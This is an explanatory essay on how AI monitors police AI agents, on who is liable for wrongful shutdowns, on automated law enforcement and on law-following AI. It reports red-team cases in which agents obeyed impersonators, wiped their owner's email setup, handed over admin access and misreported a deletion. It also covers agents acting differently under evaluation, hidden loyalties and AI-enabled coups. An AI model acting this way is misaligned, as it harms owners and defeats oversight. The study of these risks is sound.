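Suppose a company's agents take a million actions in a day, 10 of them harmful. Its monitor catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It will catch about 10 harmful actions and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alerts will be right, even though it classifies 99.9 per cent of actions correctly. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 people working eight-hour shifts to check them all. For half its alerts to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only one harmless action in 100,000.

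Ordinary security alerts can be even less precise. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack.

A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent may also be optimistic for an AI monitor. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether monitors could tell when an agent had made a decision that its user should be told about. On three benchmarks, the model Kimi K3, working from the raw records, caught 76, 86 and 50 per cent of these cases and wrongly flagged 22, 38 and 40 per cent of the cases that needed no report. The paper's method, which ties the monitor's findings to evidence, generally improved both rates.

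Deciding what a user ought to know is harder than spotting a stolen file, so these rates may not apply to security monitors. The samples were also too small to confirm a false alarm rate as low as 0.1 per cent. Each benchmark had 50 cases that needed no report, and a monitor that flagged none of them could still raise false alarms in up to 6 per cent of such cases. Confirming a rate of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 such cases with no false alarms.

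### Why a second monitor may add little

A company might add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the first monitor misses 100. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10 of those, so together they miss 1 per cent. If the second misses 60 of the 100, together they miss 6 per cent. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal the difference, because each misses 10 per cent in both cases.

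The same applies to false alarms. In the earlier example, a second monitor as accurate as the first would clear all but about one of the 1,000 false alarms if its errors were independent. If it repeated 60 per cent of the first monitor's false alarms, 600 would remain.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed. This suggests that models share misconceptions, but it is a different measure from the 60 per cent in the example, which is the chance that the second monitor misses what the first missed. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Models that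 graded other models also tended to overrate the less accurate ones, because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they had given it themselves.

A vote among many models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others outvoted it when they shared a mistake. These figures come from exam-style questions, and monitors watching agents could share more or fewer mistakes.

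A monitor may also fail to report a system like itself.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes two agents that relied on the same flawed check. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat channels. One researcher emailed two of the agents, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over his chat account. Both agents rightly rejected the email. But they confirmed their decision by asking the owner through that same chat account, where an impostor could have answered. They then treated their agreement with each other as further confirmation.

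A fixed rule can catch what two models both miss. A limit of 500 records an hour will block mass copying however convincing the agent's explanation is. It won't catch an agent that steals 400 an hour, though a model might.

### False accusations

Ash, one of the agents in the study, appeared on another agent's "arrests" list for "credential theft". A researcher had told Ash a fictional password, asked Ash to keep it secret, then pressed Ash to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its own email setup, but the email survived on the provider's server. Ash posted about the incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the researchers learned of the listing the next day. Ash had damaged its owner's property without asking him, but a monitor that acted on the list would have quarantined it for a theft it had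 not committed.

Someone can also plant an accusation. Another researcher, who was not Ash's owner, persuaded it to adopt rules in a document he could still edit. He added a list of "banned members" with alleged reasons such as violence, and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed people from the chat server, including other researchers. The document also included instructions to try to get other agents shut down, and Ash sent one of them manipulative emails. Ash refused to follow the document about half the time at first, but the researcher reworded his instructions until it complied.

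An attacker who can impersonate an agent's owner doesn't need to deceive a monitor. One researcher changed their display name to that of the owner of an AI agent called Ash. Ash detected the trick in a channel where it had already dealt with the researcher's account, but in a new private channel it accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access.

Accusations can spread quickly between agents. A researcher used the same impersonation to tell Ash that a made-up person was dangerous, and Ash emailed the warning to its entire contact list and beyond. If ten monitors raise alerts because of one such email, their alerts add no evidence to it. Shared warnings can also be useful. An agent named Doug correctly warned another agent that a researcher was probing them both, and the second agent agreed to stop complying. Recipients can check a warning if it includes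 its source and evidence.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents had no reliable way to tell whose orders to follow, and tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively. The agents also had little sense of proportion. After an agent named Ash published a researcher's name without permission, the researcher rejected each remedy it offered and demanded a bigger one, until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash's owner then told it to stay. An AI system that pursues other AI systems could, if it had the same weaknesses, obey the wrong person and go too far in carrying out the order.

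The study shows that these failures can happen but does not measure how often they do. The researchers were trying to cause them, and they ran the agents without the recommended security settings. The agents also resisted several attacks, including repeated attempts to get one agent to spread malicious instructions to others.

A false accusation can do damage even if nobody quarantines the agent, because an agent that accepts the blame may try to fix something that was already working. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests how agents respond when someone wrongly blames them for a fault and they can't reach the evidence that would clear them. The correct response is to leave the work alone and ask for the evidence.

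### Mistaken identity, escalation and hijacking

Agents can also misidentify each other, or even themselves. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages in a shared channel for another copy's and began posting its source code to compare the two. Flux's owner also made a mistake when he shut it down because he thought it was stuck in an endless loop with another agent. A person had been prompting them to continue. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that courts will have to work out which AI did what before they can hold anyone liable. It imagines an FBI inquiry in which some of the agents no longer exist, and asks whether 18 others with their own tasks and memories count as separate agents.

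Automated defenders could also trigger each other. Suppose a hospital's monitor blocks a laboratory's agent for requesting too many records. When the agent tries another connection, the monitor treats this as evasion and blocks the laboratory's whole network. The laboratory's monitor detects many failed connections, treats them as an attack and blocks the hospital. The hospital stops receiving test results, although there was no attack.

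Whether such a dispute grows depends on how strongly both monitors respond. If one responds to each move with *a* times the force and the other with *b* times, a full exchange multiplies the force by *a* × *b*, so the dispute grows if *a* × *b* is above 1.

The risk that AI monitors will escalate in response to each other is mostly hypothetical, but simple pricing programs did so in 2011. Two booksellers on Amazon each set the price of a biology book according to the other's price. One slightly undercut its rival, charging 0.998 times the rival's price, while the other charged 1.27 times, so each round raised the price by about 27 per cent. The price passed $23 million before anyone intervened. The undercutting was too small to stop the rise, and a cautious monitor may similarly fail to stop an aggressive one from escalating.

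A pursuer also needs wide access, such as the power to read every agent's messages and cancel any credential. Anyone who hijacks it gets the same access. In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network monitoring software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers used them to enter several US government departments. Dividing the pursuer's powers would reduce the damage from a hijacking. One program could read the agents' messages while another could only pause agents, so an intruder who hijacked either one would get only part of the access.

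### Who answers for a wrongful shutdown

Suppose an AI agent books a hospital's operating theatres, and an AI monitor wrongly shuts it down for a day. Staff cancel operations, and a patient's condition worsens. The hospital might blame the monitor's maker, the company operating the monitor or an official who ordered the shutdown. If someone planted false evidence to cause the shutdown, that person would deserve more blame, but the hospital may never find them.

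The closest recent dispute involves conventional security software. In July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued, claiming over $500 million in losses. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited what it owed. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue several claims, including gross negligence, without deciding whether CrowdStrike was liable.

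Makers and operators may each hold the other responsible. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns AI hiring software that allegedly discriminated against applicants. According to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), Workday said it only provided software, while employers assumed Workday was handling legal compliance. In July 2024 the judge allowed a claim to proceed that Workday had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. A company that runs a monitor for a hospital might therefore be liable even if it calls itself only a supplier. An operator can't easily blame the program either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

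The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken action against both users and makers of AI. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security, because the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent false matches, which led staff to follow and search innocent customers. In 2024 it accused Evolv of exaggerating how well its AI security scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. But in December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake reviews, on the grounds that possible misuse did not make the tool unlawful.

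These cases suggest the FTC could act against an operator that never tested its monitor, or a maker that advertised a false-alarm rate it couldn't support. It would be less likely to act against a maker merely because a customer might misuse the monitor. The FTC Act doesn't let the hospital sue for its own losses, and it doesn't cover a federal official who orders a shutdown.

That official would be hard to sue. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims against the US government but excludes claims over many decisions that involve policy judgement. Blycha and colleagues note that it is also unclear what legal protection an operator has when triggering a halt across many organisations' agents.

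The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, would let an injured patient claim compensation from the manufacturer of defective software without proving negligence. The hospital could not claim under it, because the directive does not compensate organisations. The EU's AI Act may provide little protection against the shutdown itself. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones, so its main rules may not cover a security monitor. They also argue that intermittent oversight leaves regulators poorly equipped to step in while an agent is acting.

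On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. If companies must pay when a dangerous agent escapes but not when a monitor stops a harmless one, they will set their monitors to stop too many agents. Making the monitor's operator pay for wrongful shutdowns would correct this, because the operator sets the alert threshold and decides whether an alert leads to a pause or a full stop. The operator could recover the money from the monitor's maker if the maker had misstated its error rate. If an official ordered the shutdown, the government should pay, since the operator had no choice.

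### Short holds, sealed logs and appeals

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the monitor does next. The rule for bail decisions applies here too. If only 1 per cent of alerts are right, stopping an action is worthwhile only when letting a harmful one through is at least about 100 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. Briefly pausing billing could easily meet that test, but deleting a hospital's booking agent rarely would.

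Automatic holds should therefore be short and reversible. If 1,000 false alarms each cause a 15-minute hold, the agents lose 250 hours in total, compared with 6,000 hours if each hold lasts six hours. A hold that ends by itself also limits the damage when nobody is available to review it. But an attacker could keep setting off alarms to paralyse an agent, so a person should take over after a few holds in a row.

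The owner can also limit a monitor's powers in advance. The hospital could let a monitor slow its booking agent but require a manager's approval to stop it. But that requirement would also protect anyone who hijacked the agent.

Deletion should always require a person's approval, because it can destroy the evidence that would clear the agent. That person needs evidence from outside the monitor, as any human reviewer does. The system must also verify the approver's identity with something stronger than a display name.

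A sealed log lets an investigator reconstruct what happened. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the next code no longer matches. An outside organisation keeps copies of recent codes, which stops an insider from recalculating them all unnoticed. The seal cannot prove that the entries were true or complete when the program wrote them. An AI agent called Ash reported that it had deleted a secret when the email containing it still existed, so a log should record what changed on the computer as well as the agent's account.

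Independent auditors can test monitors with planted cases, just as agencies could test their human reviewers. The auditors should give every monitor the same cases and count how many cases all the monitors miss. Auditors also need to know which systems exist. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a US government review in which only 5 of 20 federal agencies had comprehensive data on each of their uses of AI.

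The owner of an AI system that is being held should be able to appeal to someone who didn't order the hold. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes an elaborate version of this protection for AI systems that the law might one day treat as persons. After a serious harm, the system would be temporarily quarantined and then stand trial, with an agent to represent it. It would also get periodic reviews and could challenge the outcome in court. A hospital whose software is held needs similar protection for its property, even if the software has no rights. It also needs a much faster decision, because a five-day appeal is little help to patients with operations the next day.

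### The Autonomy Under Law proposal

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, combines several of these remedies. Each agent goes on an independent register that links it to a legally responsible person or company. That party approves a mandate setting out what the agent may do, written partly in ordinary language and partly in clauses that software can apply. A checkpoint outside the agent's model compares each action the mandate covers with those clauses before the action takes effect. The checkpoint can allow the action, refuse it, or refer the decision to a named person or another control system.

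In this design, an AI monitor can refuse an agent's action, ask for further approval or narrow what the agent may do, but it cannot permit anything the mandate forbids. A hijacked monitor therefore can't give an agent more authority. It could still wrongly restrict a harmless agent and, for example, cause the agent's owner to break a contract, so the mandate also limits the restrictions a monitor may impose.

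The hospital's mandate might let its agent make 40 theatre bookings an hour. If requests jumped to 200, the monitor could restrict the agent to emergencies and alert the theatre manager. If the manager found a real problem, she could revoke the agent's authority, which would cancel its credentials and those of any agents it had created. Other organisations in the scheme would refuse its requests once the revocation reached them. A contract could require notice and time to fix the fault before revocation. The design can also require two separately run checkpoints to approve especially serious actions, which helps most if they don't rely on the same model or evidence.

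The paper describes its strongest safety promises as "design claims" that still need to be formally specified, and its simulation results are not yet available. It cites a test at Flinders University in Australia, in which software that applied fixed rules to four models' answers improved every model's results across about 12,600 responses. But that system gave single answers to questions, and its developers exclude agents from their recommendations. A related system treated every source on its register as authoritative, which made it more vulnerable to instructions hidden in those sources until its developers added another check. An official register of dangerous agents could have the same weakness if someone planted a false entry.

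The design has other gaps. It cannot stop an unregistered agent from running on its owner's computer, although participating organisations can refuse to deal with such an agent. A mandate doesn't restrict anything its drafters forgot to mention. If an agent generates too many approval requests, the system may narrow its powers. This protects reviewers from overload, but an attacker could slow the hospital's agent by provoking requests. The patient whose operation was cancelled probably has no contract with the monitor's operator, so they would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

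The register's operator would also have great power over owners. It could refuse new registrations from any owner whose agents had lost their authority, and participating organisations would then turn that owner's agents away. Blycha and colleagues want the register to be independent of companies that develop or use AI. They have not settled whether it must also be independent of the companies that run the control systems, which carry out revocations. If one company did both jobs, the hospital might have to appeal to the company that had shut down its agent.

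## Enforcement that no longer depends on human officers

An AI monitor that wrongly stops an AI agent mostly harms the agent's owner and customers. Automatic enforcement can also act directly on people, for example when a program fines every driver it catches speeding or a machine blocks someone's way. This would save police time, but it would remove officers' discretion not to enforce the law.

### What officers choose not to do

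No police force can enforce every law against everyone. Officers set priorities, so a patrol looking for a drunk driver ignores a car doing 58 in a 55 mph zone. They also excuse trivial breaches and people who have a good reason for breaking the law, such as a father speeding to get a sick child to hospital.

Many laws work only because officers apply them loosely. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, describes a Maryland highway with a 55 mph limit, where anyone driving that slowly would risk being hit from behind. He suggests that strict laws with limited enforcement might be called "optimal hypocrisy", because the rule satisfies the activists who wanted it. Most drivers tolerate it because police seldom apply it to them. If a machine applied the limit to everyone, the law would become much harsher without any change in its wording.

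Police discretion can also lead to deaths. In 1999 Jessica Gonzales repeatedly asked the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, to enforce a restraining order against her estranged husband, who had taken their three daughters. The police did not, and he killed the girls. State law provided that officers "shall" arrest people who break such orders, but the US Supreme Court held in 2005 that this wording still left the police some discretion, and that Gonzales had no constitutional right to enforcement.

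Officers can refuse orders from above as well. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. The troops didn't do it, and within three hours the lawmakers had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 and said the quick vote had been possible because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

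### Fifty-two versions of one speed limit

Speeding looks like an easy law to automate because it depends on comparing a driver's speed with the limit, and a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the driver meant to speed. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested whether it is in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented at a Stanford conference covered in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

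A sensor recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute, and researchers gave the data to 52 programmers. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, describes them as computer science students. Each separately wrote a program to detect violations and issue mock tickets. The programs applied the same law to the same drive, but Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* reports that they issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

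The researchers also told some programmers to follow the letter of the law and others to follow its intent, and the second group's programs issued far fewer tickets. A third group worked from a legally reviewed specification, a condition Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) also describes. The specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them.

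An invented drive shows how the results could vary so much. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second, and a driver exceeds a 55 mph limit on four stretches of road, for ten minutes in total, without ever going faster than 59:

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 55 | 600 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 55 | 4 |
| Any journey that includes a speed above 55 | 1 |
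| Only speeds above 60 | 0 |

The legislators never had to choose between these rules, because they expected an officer to stop the car once and write one ticket. They may not have specified a margin for error either. In the experiment, the car exceeded the speed limit on hills even with cruise control set to the limit, so a program with no margin would have fined a driver who was trying to obey.

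*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) finds the same problem more generally. Laws written in ordinary language are often too vague or incomplete for software to enforce unless someone chooses between several readings.

Speed cameras have issued tickets for decades, so speeding laws can be automated, but the experiment shows that whoever writes the code makes policy, perhaps without noticing. A legislature could make these choices instead by setting the margin and the way offences are counted, and it could require tests on recorded journeys before the program fines anyone. Without such rules, one programmer's odd reading of the law would affect every driver, much as a harsh setting in a risk score affects everyone who is scored.

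Language models may extend automatic enforcement to laws that don't depend on a number, such as a ban on careless driving. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* predicts that AI will greatly expand the range of laws that machines can enforce, and cites breathalysers as a warning. American courts have found serious flaws in these devices and their software, but defendants still struggle to get access to the source code. Without access to the program that issued a fine, a driver can't easily show that it applied the law incorrectly.

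### The case for replacing the officer

Officers with discretion often favour some groups over others. In Florida the fine for speeding rises sharply at certain speeds, and officers often record a speed just below one of these points to spare the driver the higher fine. Goncalves and Mello (2021) found in *A Few Bad Apples?* that Florida Highway Patrol officers gave this discount to minority drivers less often than to white drivers. They estimated that 42 per cent of officers discriminated. Cameras that record the true speed remove the discount for all drivers.

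Evidence from Chicago also favours cameras. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu et al., 2024) estimated the racial mix of drivers on particular roads. Where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54 per cent of the camera tickets but made up about 70 per cent of the people police stopped. However, even cameras that treat each passing driver equally can burden one neighbourhood more than another, depending on where the city puts them. ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in the city's mostly Black and Hispanic areas received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas, partly because their cameras were often on wide roads that encourage speeding.

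A ticket in the post also avoids a roadside confrontation. The New York Times found that, over five years, American police killed more than 400 drivers and passengers who had no gun or knife and were not being chased for a violent crime. Some had been stopped for offences that a camera could have recorded. Newly Possible's *Ideal enforcement* goes further and imagines roads where every vehicle is automated and programmed to obey the limit, which would end speeding tickets and the encounters with police that come with them.

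Automated systems can also keep more complete records, which help catch officers who misuse the systems. The Spokesman-Review reports that a former officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to using police databases and Flock's license plate readers to monitor his wife, a mistress and several romantic rivals. Flock says its permanent logs help expose such abuse. Without these systems, an officer could follow someone in his own car and leave no log, but he couldn't search a network of cameras.

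These are good reasons to automate some enforcement, but people may not accept it even when it works. Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023), whose study Van Doren reviews, ran a randomised trial in Fresno, California, where the city restricted when households could water their lawns. Automatic enforcement with smart water meters raised the share of households punished from 0.1 to 14 per cent. Violations fell by 17 per cent and water use by 3 per cent, but complaints rose about twelvefold and the city cancelled the scheme.

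Lower fines might have been fairer in Fresno, because legislators often set a fine on the assumption that police will catch few offenders. If police catch one speeding driver in 1,000, a $200 fine costs a driver 20 cents per offence on average. If an automated system caught every offence, a 20-cent fine would cost the driver the same, and keeping the $200 fine would make speeding 1,000 times as expensive. A city that automates enforcement should therefore reconsider its penalties as well as its code.

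Lower fines would not solve every problem with what Kolt calls "perfect enforcement", in which AI agents detect and punish even the smallest offence. He worries that people could no longer resist an unjust law through civil disobedience, and that the authorities might punish someone before that person could challenge the law in court. Both dangers are greater for rules about protest or speech than for speed limits. A government could use cameras on roads but leave enforcement at demonstrations to officers.

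### How close the machines are

Police mostly use drones to observe. In Chula Vista, California, police have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018, often before a patrol car arrives. A remote pilot watches the scene and tells officers what to expect, or that they don't need to come. In 2026 the council in Maui County, Hawaii, approved a $1.7 million expansion of police technology, including cameras and drones with AI support for monitoring and emergency response.

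Arming drones has been much more controversial. In June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing a drone with a stun weapon to stop such attacks. Weeks earlier, its ethics board had voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of the idea. Axon halted the project after three days, and nine members of the board resigned. Still, in 2025 Florida funded a trial in schools of another company's drones, which remote pilots can fly at a gunman and use to spray him with an irritant.

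On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots carrying explosives against extremely dangerous suspects. After protests, they banned this on 6 December, at least temporarily, and sent the policy back to a committee. Police in Dallas had already used a robot carrying a bomb in July 2016 to kill a man who had shot five officers dead.

A person controlled the machine in each of these cases, so someone could still refuse to use it. Remote operators aren't in danger, so they have less reason to shoot. But they see only what the camera shows them, and software that flies the drones could let one operator handle several at once.

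None of these machines can handcuff a person, search him and take him to a cell. Machines are closer to being able to stop people, because some kinds of stop need no robot. General Motors' OnStar service has been able to slow a stolen car remotely at police request since 2009. A similar command could hold a driver at the roadside until officers arrived, or lock a building's doors.

### Would rulers still need people?

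*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could help a small group seize power. Rulers have always needed many soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and these people can refuse. If AI could do their work, rulers would need fewer of them, and whoever controlled the AI would control the state's power to coerce people. The argument concerns systems much more capable than today's police tools.

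South Korea's experience supports the claim that cooperation matters. An unlawful order is harder to carry out when it needs more people. If each person has a 90 per cent chance of obeying and decides independently, the chance that everyone obeys is roughly 12 per cent for an order that needs 20 people and 73 per cent for one that needs three. In practice people don't decide independently, since one officer's refusal may encourage others to refuse, and fear of punishment may make them all obey.

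Refusal is also a weak check if the ruler can replace those who refuse. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing's Tiananmen Square. The authorities jailed him, and his army went in under other commanders. A ruler needs only enough people to obey, so the 12 per cent in the example understates his chances if he can make such replacements.

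AI can already reduce the number of people a state needs to watch its population, which is the best-supported part of the argument that enforcement could stop depending on human officers. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people, as well as a large network of informants. Software can now transcribe calls, search messages and follow cars without anyone listening or watching.

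Physical force still depends on people, so for now AI helps a state more with finding opponents than with detaining them. Western Australia's cameras scanned nearly 1.4 million faces, but officers made all 122 arrests. A state also needs people to repair its drones, guard its prisons and run its data centres. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds that ordinary workers can make a coup less profitable by withholding their labour, so a ruler would be safer if AI had replaced them too.

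Even if AI did most of the work of coercion, control of it could still be divided among several people and institutions. Several agencies could use systems from different suppliers, and courts and legislators could inspect those systems. A supplier can also refuse to help, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance, though a government may buy from another supplier. Davidson and his co-authors are most concerned about three ways around such checks. Leaders could build AI systems that are loyal to them personally, someone could hide a secret loyalty in a system that others trust, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself.

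Secret loyalties are the hardest to guard against, because having separate agencies would not help if their systems all contained the same hidden instruction. Kolt expects many legal AI agents to rely on a handful of underlying models, which would give them the same flaws. If copies of one model replaced the 20 officers in the example, they might all obey an unlawful order or all refuse it, so it matters a great deal which the model would do.

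### Building agents that refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to break the law for the people they serve. They call these agents "law-following AIs", and call agents that obey without this limit "AI henchmen". *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a government should verify that its agents will obey the law even when someone tells them not to.

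Robert Dillon was arrested after a false face match. If a law-following AI agent had drafted the warrant application, it could have refused to leave out his denial and the restaurant manager's remark that the culprit was a regular customer. But the detective could still have written the application himself, so the refusal would have protected Dillon only if the agent had also alerted someone else.

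The proposal is partly a response to gaps in liability. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a prisoner for disrespect by forging a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state would probably pay the damages. He could not sue an AI warden, because it isn't a "person" under that law. The medical staff would not be liable because the AI had deceived them, and in some states the government would also be immune, leaving the prisoner with nobody to sue.

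Punishment might not deter such an agent either, since it has no career or freedom to lose. Its developers would therefore have to build in a reason to obey the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the proposal's main legal innovation is giving agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. An agent's conduct could then be illegal without the agent having a right to own property or vote.

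O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to enforce a requirement that government AI agents obey the law. A government could bar an agent from sensitive work until tests showed that it reliably followed the law. Courts could cancel orders that a lawless agent had issued. Chips could be designed not to run agents without a certificate, though this would give great power to whoever issued the certificates. The researchers also consider a ban on government AI agents, but are sceptical of it because agents could improve public services, governments may need trusted AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals may adopt agents anyway.

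Testing is a weak point because, as Kolt notes, current agents can often tell when they are being evaluated and behave differently. A very capable agent might avoid obvious offences during a test and commit hidden ones later. Kolt also reports that simply telling an agent to comply with the relevant law can improve its behaviour, which is encouraging for ordinary mistakes but not for an agent with a secret loyalty.

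### Who decides what is lawful

Even an agent that obeys the law perfectly needs to know what the law requires. It could rely on its own reading of statutes and cases, but O'Keefe and colleagues warn that this might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions. If thousands of copies acted on the same conclusion, they could disrupt the legal system.

They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction must exclude improper influences. An action would not be lawful just because the agent expected to win by bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon.

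An AI agent could readily predict a court's ruling on an order like the one Yoon allegedly gave, since it is hard to imagine an independent court approving the removal of lawmakers to prevent a vote. Predicting the ruling on martial law as a whole would be harder, because the Constitutional Court took four months to reach it and an agent would have had minutes. Many questions about executive power never reach a court, so there would be no ruling to predict. In doubtful cases the agent could stop and consult a lawyer, but this would be a weaker safeguard if the lawyer worked for the person who gave the order.

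The American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If an AI agent must accept them, a president could get it to treat an order as lawful by having a lawyer approve the order. If the agent may reject them, it overrules an elected official, and Congress might be interfering with the president's constitutional powers by requiring agents that can do this. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) gathers ideas from more than forty scholars without trying to record a consensus.

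Giving the decision to courts also concentrates power. If one district judge could change how every government agent interpreted a law, a single mistaken ruling would immediately affect them all. Anyone hoping to control the agents would also have a strong reason to pressure that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. Any one judge's personal views would then matter less, and it would be harder to know in advance whom to bribe or threaten.

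A law-following agent offers little protection against unjust laws, and a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law. In October 2018 Xinjiang's government amended a regulation to authorise internment camps it had been running since 2017. A law-following agent might have refused to help run the camps before the amendment, but probably not after it. Human officers sometimes refuse orders that are legal but cruel. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve, and that agents should perhaps not follow every law perfectly. But an agent free to disobey laws it considers unjust would need values of its own, and people would have to trust whoever chose them.
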